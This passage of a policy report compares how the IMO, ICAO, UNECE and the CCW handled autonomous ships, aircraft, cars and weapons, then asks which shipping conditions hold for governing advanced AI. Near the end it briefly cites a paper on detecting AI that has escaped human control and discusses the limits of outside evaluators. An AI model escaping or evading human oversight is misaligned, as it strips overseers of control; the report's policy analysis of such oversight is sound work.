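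The group started from a base text that the Secretariat had compiled with the chair, Henrik Tunfors of Sweden, from the volunteers' summaries and the other papers. Whoever prepares such a text decides its order and how to word the compromises, and delegations with five days to finish tend to argue only about the passages they dislike.

Charles McHardy of the Marshall Islands was the chair by the autumn of 2025. His government also led the correspondence group on the Code and had reviewed COLREG. Before MSC 111, McHardy and the Secretariat checked the draft for inconsistent terms, and an expert checked part III against the IMO's guidelines for goal-based rules. The Secretariat then combined the changes into the text that the working group finalised. The Secretariat also drew up the first list of topics for the experience-building phase, from MSC decisions going back to 2017.

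These officials worked openly and under instruction. The working group had asked for the check on terms, the MSC approved the base text, and any state could propose amendments to it. Still, a small delegation that misses the meetings will usually first see the rules in a version that the chair and the Secretariat have arranged.

### Who wrote the papers in 2026

Governments and observer organisations submitted 14 papers on autonomous ships to MSC 111, not counting two that were for information only. By the IMO's account, the authors were:

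- Britain, with four papers of its own and a share in a fifth,
- IACS, with two of its own and a share in the British one,
- Russia, with two,
- China, Japan, South Korea and the industry association One Sea, with one each, and
- Norway, with one, together with co-sponsors that the report does not name.

Spain and the United Arab Emirates wrote the joint paper with Britain and IACS. No African, Latin American or Pacific state is named as an author.

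Papers that contain a complete text have the most effect. The draft Code had no forms for certificates, so China wrote a set. Britain proposed a different format for the records attached to the certificates, and IACS proposed corrections. The MSC instructed its working group to work from China's forms and take the other two proposals into account. The Marshall Islands had gained the same advantage with its draft on lifeboat gear.

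### Open registries and companies in national delegations

An open registry accepts foreign-owned ships. Registries earn fees from the tonnage they attract, so they have a reason to keep shipowners content. Several of the largest belong to small states. Transparency International, the anti-corruption organisation, examined the IMO's governance in 2018 and found that Panama, Liberia, the Marshall Islands, Malta and the Bahamas together paid more than two-fifths of member states' contributions. It also criticised the rule that journalists could not name speakers at meetings without the speakers' consent.

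Company staff can also sit in national delegations. InfluenceMap, a research group that tracks corporate lobbying, reported in 2017 that 31% of the countries at a recent session of the marine environment committee had business representatives in their delegations. American companies run the ship registers of Liberia and the Marshall Islands for their governments, so it can be hard to know whether a delegate is speaking for the country or for its register.

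The registries' customers do not decide everything. The Marshall Islands, for example, has been among the leading advocates of a levy on shipping's carbon emissions, which many shipowners' governments resisted. InfluenceMap's figure is for the environment committee. The list from the 2021 working group on autonomous ships names countries but not the individuals who represented them, so nobody can do the same count from it.

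MSC reports also make it difficult to hold delegations to account in other ways. At MSC 111, "several delegations" wanted to postpone the binding code to 2036, and "this State" reserved the right to control entry to its waters, but the report does not name any of them. Delegations that want their position on record can have their statements annexed to a report.

A good defence of industry's role is that regulators could not have written these rules without it. Classification societies had published design criteria for autonomous ships before the IMO began its work, as the sponsors acknowledged in 2017. One of IACS's papers for MSC 111 checked whether the proposed certificates matched the requirements in the Code's chapters. This work is dull but necessary, and few governments have staff who could do it.

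The defence is stronger for supplying information than for supplying votes or wording. Classification societies have a stake in rules that rely on case-by-case approval. A government can take their advice and still list the advisers by employer. The seafarers' record in these negotiations also shows that companies do not hold all the relevant expertise.

### What seafarers asked for

The sponsors of the 2017 proposal had to complete an IMO checklist on the "human element", meaning the people whose work a rule affects. They answered that a review would in itself have no implications for people, though they expected it to consider how people and autonomous ships would interact. The ITF disagreed. Its *Comments on MSC 98/20/2* (2017) objected that the proposal rested on an unverified assumption that unmanned ships are as safe and reliable as manned ones, and made six requests.

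| Request | Outcome |
|---|---|
| A precise definition of an autonomous ship | A broad working definition, which the Code keeps and narrows slightly |
| A legal report on IMO treaties and UNCLOS | The Legal Committee reviewed its own treaties; the MSC's review did not include UNCLOS |
| Coverage of partly crewed ships under remote control | Granted |
| A study of human factors aboard and ashore | Reviewers were to take them into account; the Code has a chapter on manning and training |
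| A study of whether the technology is reliable | Not part of the review; the Code requires testing but sets few figures |
| Consideration of a formal safety assessment, the IMO's method for weighing risks and costs | No assessment in the review; under the Code each company assesses its own ship |

The ITF was most successful in its request on scope, though it may have had little to do with that outcome, since the sponsors had described "entirely or partly unmanned" ships from the start. It was least successful on reliability, where it turned out to be right. The ITF asked the MSC to examine the reliability of the ships' software and communications, and four years later Finland complained that the exercise had neglected testing and certification. If the committee had accepted the ITF's request, it could have used those years to collect evidence.

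Seafarers' representatives can be satisfied with much of the Code. Every ship has a human master, remote operators need qualifications no lower than those in STCW, and the master should be aboard if anyone else is. These provisions also suited governments worried about UNCLOS, so it is hard to say how much the unions and captains contributed. They did not get a limit on how many ships one master may command, an issue that three professional and labour bodies, Germany and others had wanted to postpone. The Code also leaves open whether a remote operator is a seafarer, and the MSC regards operators' labour rights as a matter for the ILO.

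Staffing limited what these bodies could do. The ITF sent papers and delegates, but IFSMA had warned that it could not follow the work without a volunteer. Companies that develop autonomous ships, by contrast, can treat attendance as a business expense.

### Jobs and capacity

The Cook Islands raised the most direct objection at MSC 111. Its delegation thought the draft Code gave too little weight to the human element, and asked how the IMO would ensure a just and equitable transition to other work for the many seafarers, particularly from developing countries, who might lose their jobs. The MSC recorded the concern, but none of the six tasks it then gave its working group was about employment, nor are any of the draft tasks for MSC 112.

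The IMO has not always treated jobs as outside its remit, although one can argue that they are beyond the competence of a safety committee and should be left to the ILO or national governments. *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (Gao, 2026) reports that, in the climate negotiations, the IMO's own summary lists provisions for a just and equitable transition as a key part of the package. The climate measures would raise money that could pay for such provisions, whereas the Code raises none. The Cook Islands also had little to bargain with, because the MSC could adopt the Code without its support.

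Delegations also raised concerns about capacity, because many developing countries are not yet equipped to oversee autonomous ships. They wanted the experience-building phase to be inclusive and to take account of archipelagic, port, coastal and seafarer-supplying states. Autonomous ships will affect these states even if they never register one, because the ships may call at their ports or pass their coasts.

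So far, the working group has been instructed to take the discussion of poorer administrations' needs into account. The IMO has a procedure for assessing whether new mandatory rules require help for these administrations, and its Council had invited the committees to consider updating it. The procedure could matter for the binding code because, without help, a flag State that cannot assess a navigation system itself will have to rely on the classification society that the shipowner pays.

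Taking part has become somewhat easier because a state that registers online now counts as present in the MSC's plenary sessions. This saves a small ministry the cost of ten days in London, but the ministry still needs an engineer to write a paper. Developing countries also don't all want the same thing. India led two reviews, and China did more of the reviewing than most rich states.

### How powerful states stopped the climate framework

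The MSC adopted the Code without a vote, and no large state had much to lose from it. The IMO's attempt to cut greenhouse gas emissions from ships has gone differently. In April 2025 the Marine Environment Protection Committee approved the Net-Zero Framework, which combines a global fuel standard with a price on emissions. It planned to adopt the framework at an extraordinary session from 14 to 17 October, as an amendment to the convention on pollution from ships.

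The United States campaigned against adopting the framework. Four cabinet members, including Rubio and Lutnick, rejected it as a global carbon tax in their *Joint Statement on Protecting American Consumers and Shipping Industries*. A week before the vote, the US government announced that it was considering visa restrictions on countries that supported the framework (Mcarthur, *US Rejects UN’s Global Carbon Tax Proposal*, 2025). It was also considering sanctions, tariffs and port fees, according to The Maritime Executive's *Rubio and Duffy Threaten IMO Member States Ahead of Climate Vote* (2025).

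The private threats, which nine diplomats described in The San Juan Daily Star, were more personal. An Asian ambassador heard that the country's sailors would not be allowed ashore in American ports if it voted for the plan, and Caribbean diplomats heard they might be barred from entering the United States. European officials gave a similar account in POLITICO's *US accused of threatening EU diplomats in bid to kill shipping rules*. The sources are anonymous, but they come from several governments, including the American one, and the public statements had already threatened some of the same measures.

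On the last day, Saudi Arabia called for a vote on adjourning the session for a year. The motion passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions and eight states absent, according to Lloyd's List. Russia and China voted for the delay. So did some states that had backed the framework in April, while Japan, Greece and Cyprus abstained, according to Argus' *IMO meeting fails to adopt GHG pricing* (2025). The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* (2025) reports that the Secretariat suggested the vote on adjournment. Both accounts may be right, if officials advised a vote on a motion the Saudis had made.

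The procedure favoured the framework's opponents, who needed only a simple majority to adjourn, while adoption required two-thirds of the treaty parties voting. If four of the 57 states that voted to adjourn had voted against it, the motion would have failed in a tie, but the framework's supporters would still have been well short of two-thirds. Even after adoption, states with more than half of the world's registered tonnage could have overturned the framework by objecting, and Liberia, one of the largest registries, was among the opponents.

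It is uncertain whether the American campaign was decisive. Nine diplomats thought it effectively ended the deal, but oil exporters would have opposed the framework anyway. The framework had the support of 63 states in April, before the pressure peaked, and 49 states later voted against delaying it. This drop suggests that the campaign reduced support, although voting to postpone the framework is not quite the same as voting against it.

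### What has happened since

At first the framework seemed to recover. Nearly 100 delegations spoke at the committee's next session, and the Secretary-General, Arsenio Dominguez, said the IMO was "back on track", according to IMO's *Marine Environment Protection Committee “back on track” towards consensus* (2026). The committee tentatively scheduled the adjourned session to resume on 4 December 2026. The framework came through another round of talks in September largely intact, according to Schuler's *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks* (2026).

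The IMO did not hold the vote on its Net-Zero Framework. A working group ended without an agreed text, and several delegations now argued that mandatory payments did not belong in that part of the pollution convention. According to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026), on 30 November the IMO gave the day reserved for the vote to the committee's ordinary session. MarineLink's *IMO Talks End Without Decision on Shipping Carbon Price* (2026) reported that the United States offered a voluntary reward scheme in place of a carbon price.

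On 4 December the session closed with an outline for a new text. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes two main changes. A single schedule for cutting emissions replaces the framework's two tiers, at least at first. A company that misses its target could invest in cleaner shipping, possibly at a profit, instead of paying into a common fund. The rules would take effect in 2029, two years later than planned, and compliance would begin in 2030. Governments are to negotiate the new text in April, when Tonga fears the remaining disagreements will be insurmountable.

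Dominguez, the Secretary-General, defended the decision not to force a vote. According to Gao, he thought a narrow win would make later work on guidelines and certification harder. That is a serious argument, since the IMO depends on its members to enforce what it adopts. But the states that refused to agree have now won two postponements and a weaker draft, which gives them little reason to settle in April.

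States could use the same tactic against the binding code for autonomous ships. The United States helped start work on the code, and no large state has opposed it so far. But its planned adoption falls just before the 2030 cut-off in the MSC's cycle, so a simple majority vote to adjourn for one year would delay the code by four years.

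## How other treaty bodies have handled autonomous aircraft, cars and weapons

Other treaty bodies before the IMO had rules that assumed a person at the controls. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air transport, began work on aircraft without a pilot on board in 2005. The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), whose vehicle rules many countries outside Europe also use, adopted rules for driverless cars in June 2026, a month after the IMO adopted its Code. States have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) since 2014, and in November 2026 they could not agree to start negotiating a treaty. Compared with these efforts, the nine years the IMO took to adopt a voluntary Code look fairly ordinary.

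### Aircraft

The Chicago Convention of 1944, which created ICAO, had a rule on pilotless aircraft, carried over from a 1929 amendment to an older treaty. Under article 8, an aircraft that can fly without a pilot may do so over another country only with that country's special authorization. Each state must also make sure that such flights do not endanger other civil aircraft. In 2003 an ICAO conference endorsed the view that article 8 covers all aircraft with no pilot on board, including those steered from the ground.

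Crewless flight was therefore legal from the start, but only with permission from every country on the route. The problems were mostly in the annexes to the convention, which contain ICAO's technical standards. The licensing standards were written for pilots in the cockpit. The rules of the air relied on pilots to see other aircraft and keep clear of them. The interception procedure also relied on a pilot on board, who had to see the military aircraft signal by rocking its wings. The convention itself requires an aircraft to carry its crew's licences, much as ships must carry certificates.

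ICAO amended its annexes one at a time, whereas the IMO reviewed all its rules at once. ICAO's Air Navigation Commission, a body of technical experts, asked for a consultation on unmanned aircraft in 2005. A study group followed in 2007 and a permanent panel in 2014. In 2011, before amending the annexes, ICAO took the view that only remotely piloted aircraft could join ordinary international traffic in the foreseeable future, and it left aside aircraft that allow no pilot to intervene. For the rules on operators, the panel consulted about 15 other expert groups in eight rounds, according to Unmanned Airspace's *ICAO RPAS panel approves Annex 6 Part IV*.

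Those rules are Part IV of Annex 6. The ICAO Council adopted them on 18 March 2024, they took effect on 22 July 2024, and they have applied since 26 November 2026, according to standart.aero's *Operation of Aircraft. Part IV. International Operations*, a bookseller's description of the text. Uniting Aviation's *Paving the way for safe and efficient remotely piloted aircraft systems* gives the same application date. Part IV sets out what a company needs to get an operator certificate from its government. According to ICAO's *Annex 6*, it covers only aircraft that have an airworthiness certificate and fly internationally, so it leaves out the small drones that most people have seen.

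When the Council adopted Part IV, ICAO described the basic building blocks of a framework as being in place. Other annexes now cover licences for remote pilots, airworthiness and safety management. But the organisation was still finalising its provisions on several subjects, which Unmanned Airspace lists:

- detecting and avoiding other aircraft,
- procedures for the radio link between pilot and aircraft,
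- interception, and
- the use of airports.

These are among the jobs for which a person in the cockpit is most useful. ICAO wrote the easier rules first and, after 21 years, has not finished the hard ones. The IMO put its requirements on lookout and lost connections into one text, but most of them are goals without figures. ICAO's standards on avoiding other aircraft will need to be more exact, since two aircraft closing on each other may have only seconds to react.

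The ICAO Council adopts binding standards by a two-thirds majority, and a standard takes effect unless a majority of member states disapproves. This resembles tacit acceptance at the IMO. However, article 38 of the convention allows a state that finds a standard impracticable to notify ICAO of a "difference" and follow its own rule. Australia publishes its differences annex by annex, and the May 2026 edition, Airservices Australia's *Differences from ICAO Standards, Recommended Practices and Procedures* (2026), already had a place for Part IV. Article 8 also still applies, so a certified operator must ask each country for permission. Changing that article would require a formal amendment ratified by two-thirds of ICAO's members.

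### Cars

UNECE deals with cars in two separate forums. One is responsible for traffic rules and the other for the vehicles themselves.

Two road traffic conventions, signed in Geneva in 1949 and in Vienna in 1968, require every moving vehicle to have a driver. This is as basic as the UNCLOS requirement that every ship have a master, but UNECE's member states could amend the road conventions, whereas the IMO cannot amend UNCLOS. The member states began with a non-binding resolution on automated vehicles in 2018. In July 2020 Belgium, Finland, France, Luxembourg, Portugal, Russia, Sweden and Switzerland proposed adding article 34 bis to the 1968 convention (text in UNECE 2020).

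Article 34 bis keeps the driver requirement but treats it as satisfied while an automated driving system is in use. The system must comply with domestic technical regulations and any international ones that apply, and its use must comply with domestic traffic law. The forum on traffic rules adopted the article in September 2020. According to the British Department for Transport's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Proposal of Amendment to Article 1* (2021), it would take effect unless, within twelve months, a third of the parties rejected it or asked for a conference. Too few did, and the article has been in force since 14 July 2022, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Amendment to Article 1 and new Article 34bis of 1968 Convention*.

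The change took two years, far less time than the IMO's Code, but the article does much less. It applies only within the territory of the state whose rules the vehicle meets, so a driverless lorry would need a new legal basis in each country it entered. States did not amend the 1949 convention, the only one of the two to which the United States and Japan are parties. Britain considered both conventions flexible enough already and called the amendment a clarification. A separate group of experts, which met in December 2025, has been working on a new legal instrument on the use of automated vehicles in traffic, according to the United Nations' *Group of Experts on Drafting a New Legal Instrument* (2025).

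The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations sets standards for cars under two agreements. Parties to the 1958 agreement, such as the EU states, Japan and Britain, approve each model before sale and recognise one another's approvals. Parties to the 1998 agreement write "global technical regulations" that each then puts into its own law. The United States, Canada and China are parties only to the 1998 agreement.

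In January 2026 a Canadian delegate traced the forum's work on automated driving back a decade, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), which draws on the session records. The first major result was Regulation 157 of 2020, on systems that keep a car in its lane. It originally allowed the car to drive itself on motorways at up to 60 kilometres per hour, with a driver ready to take over on request, according to Macau Business' *UN adopts 1st intl regulation for level 3 automation in heavy vehicles*. A later amendment raised the limit to 130. By regulating one function on one type of road, the forum gained experience with approvals before it had to regulate cars with no driver.

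The forum also had its own version of the scoping exercise. Its specialist groups screened the existing vehicle regulations, and the results appeared in GlobalAutoRegs' *Report on the fitness of UN Regulations and UN Global Technical Regulations* (2023). For each regulation, the groups had to establish:

1. whether the regulation was relevant to automated cars,
2. whether it was ready for them, and
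3. if it was not ready, how large the change would have to be.

The third step improves on the IMO's method, which recorded the kind of remedy but not the amount of work. The screening also turned up practical problems. A laboratory cannot test the brakes in the usual way if the car has no brake pedal, so the report recommended a special test mode. Nobody had yet decided what an automated car should do if a passenger unfastens a seat belt.

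The groups that had screened the regulations then amended them. (At the IMO, volunteer governments did the review, and the specialist sub-committees did not receive the work until May 2026.) In November 2025 France warned, on behalf of the groups' chairs, that some amendments might be late and offered to split the package between June and November 2026. The forum kept to June, and the European Commission suggested that single governments could submit amendments directly if a group was late. GlobalAutoRegs' *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (2025) shows the effect on the passive safety group, whose work includes seat belts and crash protection. That group adopted 18 sets of amendments in one four-day session in December 2025. One set amended the regulation that protects drivers from the steering column in a crash, which is hard to apply to a car with no steering wheel.

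The forum adopted the whole package on 24 June 2026, on the schedule UNECE had announced two years earlier, according to SpaceDaily's *Autonomous car rules advancing faster than the vehicles themselves* (2024). The package consists of a global technical regulation under the 1998 agreement, a matching regulation under the 1958 one, and amendments to about 90 existing regulations. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a manufacturer needs an audited safety management system and must show through simulation, track tests and trials on real roads that the car drives at least as well as a competent human. It must also monitor its cars after sale and report how they perform.

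"A competent human driver" is about as loose a standard as the IMO's "conventional ship". The reporting duty is stronger than the IMO's arrangement, because the rules require carmakers to submit data, while the IMO's experience-building phase depends on companies and states volunteering theirs.

The formal notice of the regulation under the 1958 agreement, United Nations (2026), is dated 30 July 2026 and gives the parties six months to object. If no more than a fifth of them do, the regulation enters into force at the end of January 2027, except for parties that have objected or have given notice that they will not apply it yet. UN News had wrongly expected this to take about a month. The global technical regulation is weaker, because a state that votes for one only has to put it through its own rule-making process, which may end in rejection. The United States planned to publish the draft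 for public comment. China has based a national regulation on it and added more detailed provisions, so a manufacturer may still need to satisfy different rules in different markets. The forum expects final drafts of the next amendments by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

### Weapons

The CCW, which dates from 1980, restricts weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately. Its five protocols cover undetectable fragments, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war (Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs, *Disarmament and non-proliferation*). An autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets without human intervention.

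The main dispute is whether existing law already deals adequately with autonomous weapons. The general laws of war require those who plan or decide on an attack to do what they can to check that the target is military. Opponents of a treaty think these duties already bind anyone who uses an autonomous weapon. Supporters think states wrote them for people who judge each situation as it arises. According to Swissinfo, critics doubt that a machine could recognise a wounded soldier, whom the law protects. With ships and cars, enthusiasts and sceptics could agree that there was a problem because the existing rules referred to a "master" or "driver".

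States discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where they made decisions by consensus. They held informal meetings of experts from 2014, and the convention's 2016 review conference set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts. The group's 2023 mandate, repeated in CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties (2025), was to formulate elements of an instrument "by consensus" and "without prejudging its nature". Because any state could block a decision, disputes over procedure could use up whole meetings. *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*, from Reaching Critical Will, a group that follows disarmament talks, describes states refusing to confirm the rules of procedure and barring observers.

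In September 2026 the group agreed on a text, with a definition of these weapons and a statement that people must keep meaningful control over them. The Dutch chair of the talks welcomed it as a milestone. Campaigners complained that it left out weapons designed to strike people directly, as World Radio Switzerland's *New global accord close to being finalised* reports.

The next review conference met in Geneva two months later to decide whether to negotiate a treaty. Magnus Løvold, who edits a newsletter that favours a treaty, tracked how the wording changed over the week. The table is based on his *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026).

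| Time | Proposed decision |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to codify existing law |
| Friday night | An instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions |
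| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

A clear majority supported the first version. Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" in the 2:00 version, and by 3:30 both terms had been removed. Part of this account relies on what delegates said about closed meetings, but the outcome is not in doubt. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the expert group has two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft a text, and that states will then decide whether it should be binding. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law was enough.

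Switzerland, which chaired the conference, called the decision a significant step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a binding instrument (ICRC, 2026). The new mandate does go further than the 2023 one, because it is for an instrument and the earlier one was only for "elements" of an instrument. But it still leaves open whether the instrument will be binding, and any state can use its veto again in 2028.

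### What separates the three bodies from the fourth

| | Ships (IMO) | Aircraft (ICAO) | Cars (UNECE) | Weapons (CCW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing treaty | SOLAS, STCW, COLREG and others | Chicago Convention, 1944 | Traffic conventions of 1949 and 1968; vehicle agreements of 1958 and 1998 | CCW of 1980 and its protocols |
| What autonomy broke | Duties of master and crew | Rules that assume a pilot in the cockpit | The driver requirement; tests that need a driver | Disputed |
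| Method | Review of the treaties, then one new code | Expert panel, annex by annex | New treaty article; screening of regulations; new regulations and amendments | Expert group bound by consensus |
| Start | 2017 | 2005 | About 2016 | 2014 |
| Result by early December 2026 | Voluntary Code | Operator rules apply; rules on avoiding other aircraft unfinished | Rules adopted in June | Two more years of drafting |
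| Binding force | None before 2032 | Binding, but states may file differences | 1958 regulation due in January 2027, with opt-outs; global regulation depends on national law | None |

The starting dates are not strictly comparable, because ICAO's is its first consultation, while the IMO's is when the MSC accepted a proposal that nine governments had already prepared. Even so, the vehicle forum took about ten years to adopt its regulations and ICAO took about 19 to adopt its operator rules, while the IMO plans to take 13 to adopt a binding code.

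The usual explanation for the failure on weapons is that the CCW decides by consensus. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The CCW has 128 parties, so the proposal would probably have passed a vote. ICAO's Council and the parties to the 1958 vehicle agreement can outvote a reluctant minority.

But other rules have been adopted by consensus. The parties to the 1998 vehicle agreement also need consensus to adopt a global technical regulation, and they reached it in June with the United States and China present. The MSC adopted the Code for autonomous ships without a vote. The CCW itself banned blinding lasers by consensus in 1995, before any army depended on them. Voting does not guarantee a result either. At the IMO, a simple majority vote adjourned discussion of the climate framework.

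The behaviour of the same governments in different forums is better evidence. Russia co-sponsored the article that lets software count as a driver, but six years later it would not accept the word "negotiate" in talks on autonomous weapons. An American delegate was "proud of the work done" on the car regulation in January 2026, but in November the United States resisted binding rules on weapons. Both countries had something to lose from weapons rules, because they are developing autonomous weapons or want to be free to. The weapons talks required consensus, so their reluctance was enough to block agreement.

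The other bodies also had less reason to expect opposition from armies and navies, because the Chicago Convention does not apply to military aircraft and the IMO's Code excludes warships. Governments could support rules for civilian drones or container ships without accepting limits on their forces, but a weapons treaty cannot exempt the military.

Majority voting in the CCW would therefore have been a partial success at best, because its protocols bind only the states that accept them, and Russia and the United States could have stayed out. States negotiated bans on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008 outside the CCW, without the United States, Russia or China. Those bans made the weapons harder to defend in public but left some of the largest arsenals untouched. Løvold expects supporters of rules on autonomous weapons to negotiate outside the CCW now as well.

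Commercial demand affected how quickly rules appeared more than whether they appeared. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that carmakers feared a vehicle developed for one market would be shut out of others. The industry had also asked for a way to certify automated driving by 2025. These pressures gave the vehicle forum a reason to keep its deadline. Few companies have been as keen to fly large pilotless aircraft across borders, which probably explains some of the 21 years ICAO took. Arms manufacturers sell to governments that set their own requirements, so a common standard would not open a market for them.

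The civilian rules were easier to write because certifiers already existed. UNECE can require a manufacturer to demonstrate that its car is safe because many governments already have an authority that judges such evidence. ICAO relies on national aviation authorities in the same way, and the IMO relies on flag States and classification societies. The nearest equivalent for weapons is a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires its parties to check whether a new weapon would be lawful to use. They do this themselves, usually in secret, and some important military powers, including the United States, are not parties to the protocol.

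The lack of a certifier will matter if the expert group in Geneva agrees on a binding text, though it did not decide the outcome there. A port inspector can board a foreign ship and ask for its certificates, but nobody has a comparable right to examine another country's targeting software. A rule on meaningful human control would therefore depend largely on each army's own assurance that it was complying.

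## Which conditions that helped with ships hold for advanced AI

Shipping had certifiers and parties that wanted common rules, both of which the weapons talks lacked. Eight features of the industry helped the IMO act. The table shows whether each also holds for advanced AI, meaning general-purpose models that can write software, do research and operate a computer, such as those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

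| Feature of shipping | Nearest AI equivalent | Does it exist in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Physical, registered ship | Data centre, or a registered model | Partly |
| One flag State answerable for it | Developer's home country | No |
| Private certifiers | Outside evaluators | A few, with access only by consent |
| Inspection in port | Power to block a service; inspection of data centres | The first does, the second doesn't |
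| Insurers who want rules | Liability insurers | Barely |
| Trade that needs uniform rules | AI services sold across borders | Partly |
| Existing treaty to amend | Treaties on ships, aircraft and cars | Only for AI inside those products |
| Slow deployment | Staged release | Only if the developer chooses it |

### The ship and its flag

A large merchant ship has an IMO number that stays with the hull through every sale and change of name. SOLAS also requires the ship to carry a record of its past flags, owners and classification societies. An AI model, by contrast, consists of a file of numbers, called weights, and the software that runs them. Its developer can copy the weights, train them further or change the model's instructions without changing the product name.

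A regulator therefore has to choose what to register. The EU's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission when it uses more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train a model. This is the closest thing to a ship's register, but the amount of computation is a rough guide to what a model can do, and a smaller model trained on a larger one's answers may fall below the threshold. Data centres are easier to find because they are large and use a great deal of electricity. But a list of them would be more like a list of shipyards. It would show where someone could build or run a model, but give no information about the models.

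Regulators can also require protections for ships other than better software. A vessel's safety is a separate matter from the reliability of its AI, which is why the scoping exercise could review hundreds of safety rules and still leave out AI, as Finland complained in 2021. A ship with mediocre recognition software can be safe if it sails only by day in quiet water, with an officer on the bridge and an anchor ready. For a general-purpose model, the equivalent protections are the developer's monitoring and its limits on who may use the model for what. These work only while the developer runs the model, so safety depends more on the model's own reliability than it does for ships.

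The government responsible for a ship is its flag State, the country where the ship is registered. When the shipping company NYK tested its navigation program on the *Iris Leader*, Panama's government authorised the trial because the ship was on Panama's register. Panama's delegation described this in a statement annexed to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 103rd session*. Flag States are themselves accountable to others. IMO's *IMSAS Audit of Finland* (2026), for example, examined how far Finland was meeting its duties as a flag, coastal and port State under the binding IMO treaties.

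No comparable rule makes one country answerable for an AI model. The developer may be in one country, the computers in three others and the users everywhere. The developer's home country is the natural candidate, and in one respect the arrangement would be easier than with ships. A shipowner can choose among dozens of registers, but most of the leading AI developers are in the United States or China and could not easily move their staff and data centres, so two governments could supervise most of them. But the two are rivals, and neither has accepted an international audit of how it supervises its AI companies. Each would have to want the other audited enough to accept an audit itself.

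### Certifiers and inspectors

Classification societies go back to 1760, when the customers of Lloyd's Coffee House in London, many of them insurers, began publishing a register of ships and their condition. Their position is secure, and the move to crewless ships did not change it. In the scoping exercise, Finland found that the IMO's code on these bodies needed no change at any degree of autonomy, because the code regulates the certifiers, not the ships.

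The nearest thing in AI is an outside evaluator such as METR, a non-profit that measures what models can do. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes the terms of METR's investigation into how much AI was speeding up AI research at the company. METR had a high level of access and could publish its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic could redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

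These terms allow some openness, and METR was candid about them, but a second expert cannot check the result. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) shows the difficulty. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much to the research, provided that AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the investigation, read the published report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed it. Outsiders can't settle the disagreement without the redacted evidence, and Anthropic both wrote the threshold and decides when it has met it.

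Shipowners also pay their classification societies. The main difference is that a society can withhold a certificate, without which a ship can hardly trade, whereas METR had nothing to withhold. Governments have also set up AI safety institutes to test models, but *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting AI that has escaped human control, calls their limits structural because their influence depends on political backing and the companies' cooperation.

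Evaluators also lack an agreed measurement. Two surveyors who gauge the thickness of a steel plate will get much the same figure. Much of the redacted evidence in the Anthropic study had several plausible interpretations, and METR and Anthropic's own researchers were both unsure how to combine it. A legal right of access would solve the access problem, but agreeing on measurements needs years of practice. Evaluators would get that practice sooner if a buyer, an insurer or a government refused models that had not been independently examined.

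Port inspection works because ships have to come into port. Inspectors can examine a ship and its papers and can hold both, and nine regional agreements let countries share what their inspectors find. The equivalent for AI is a country's control over access to its market. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country for about four weeks. This was similar to detaining a ship, and it worked because OpenAI ran the model on computers it controlled and wanted access to the Italian market.

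But the Italian authority was not inspecting the model. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) notes that some observers have asked whether AI needs a system for detecting and inspecting large data centres, partly like the safeguards on nuclear material. No international agreement provides for this yet. An inspector inside a data centre would see racks of servers but would still need the developer's records to learn what they were computing. Shipping will soon face a mild form of this problem. India's review of the load lines convention asked how inspectors should apply the convention's control measures to a ship with no seafarers aboard.

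### Insurers, traders and treaties

Insurers want rules for ships because they pay for the accidents. The twelve mutual insurers in the International Group cover about 90% of ocean-going tonnage against third-party claims. Some IMO conventions require owners to carry insurance, for example against oil spills. Liability is often capped, which makes the risk easier to price, and insurers have long records of what goes wrong.

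AI insurers have few such records. In 2025 several large American insurers asked regulators to let them exclude AI claims from ordinary business policies. An insurer that leaves a market has no reason to help write its rules. Specialist cover exists, but losses from a disaster caused by a general-purpose model could exceed any insurer's capital, and nobody can yet say how likely such a disaster is. Legislators could make AI easier to insure by settling who is liable, capping the liability and making cover compulsory up to the cap. The public would bear any losses above the cap, as it does for nuclear power.

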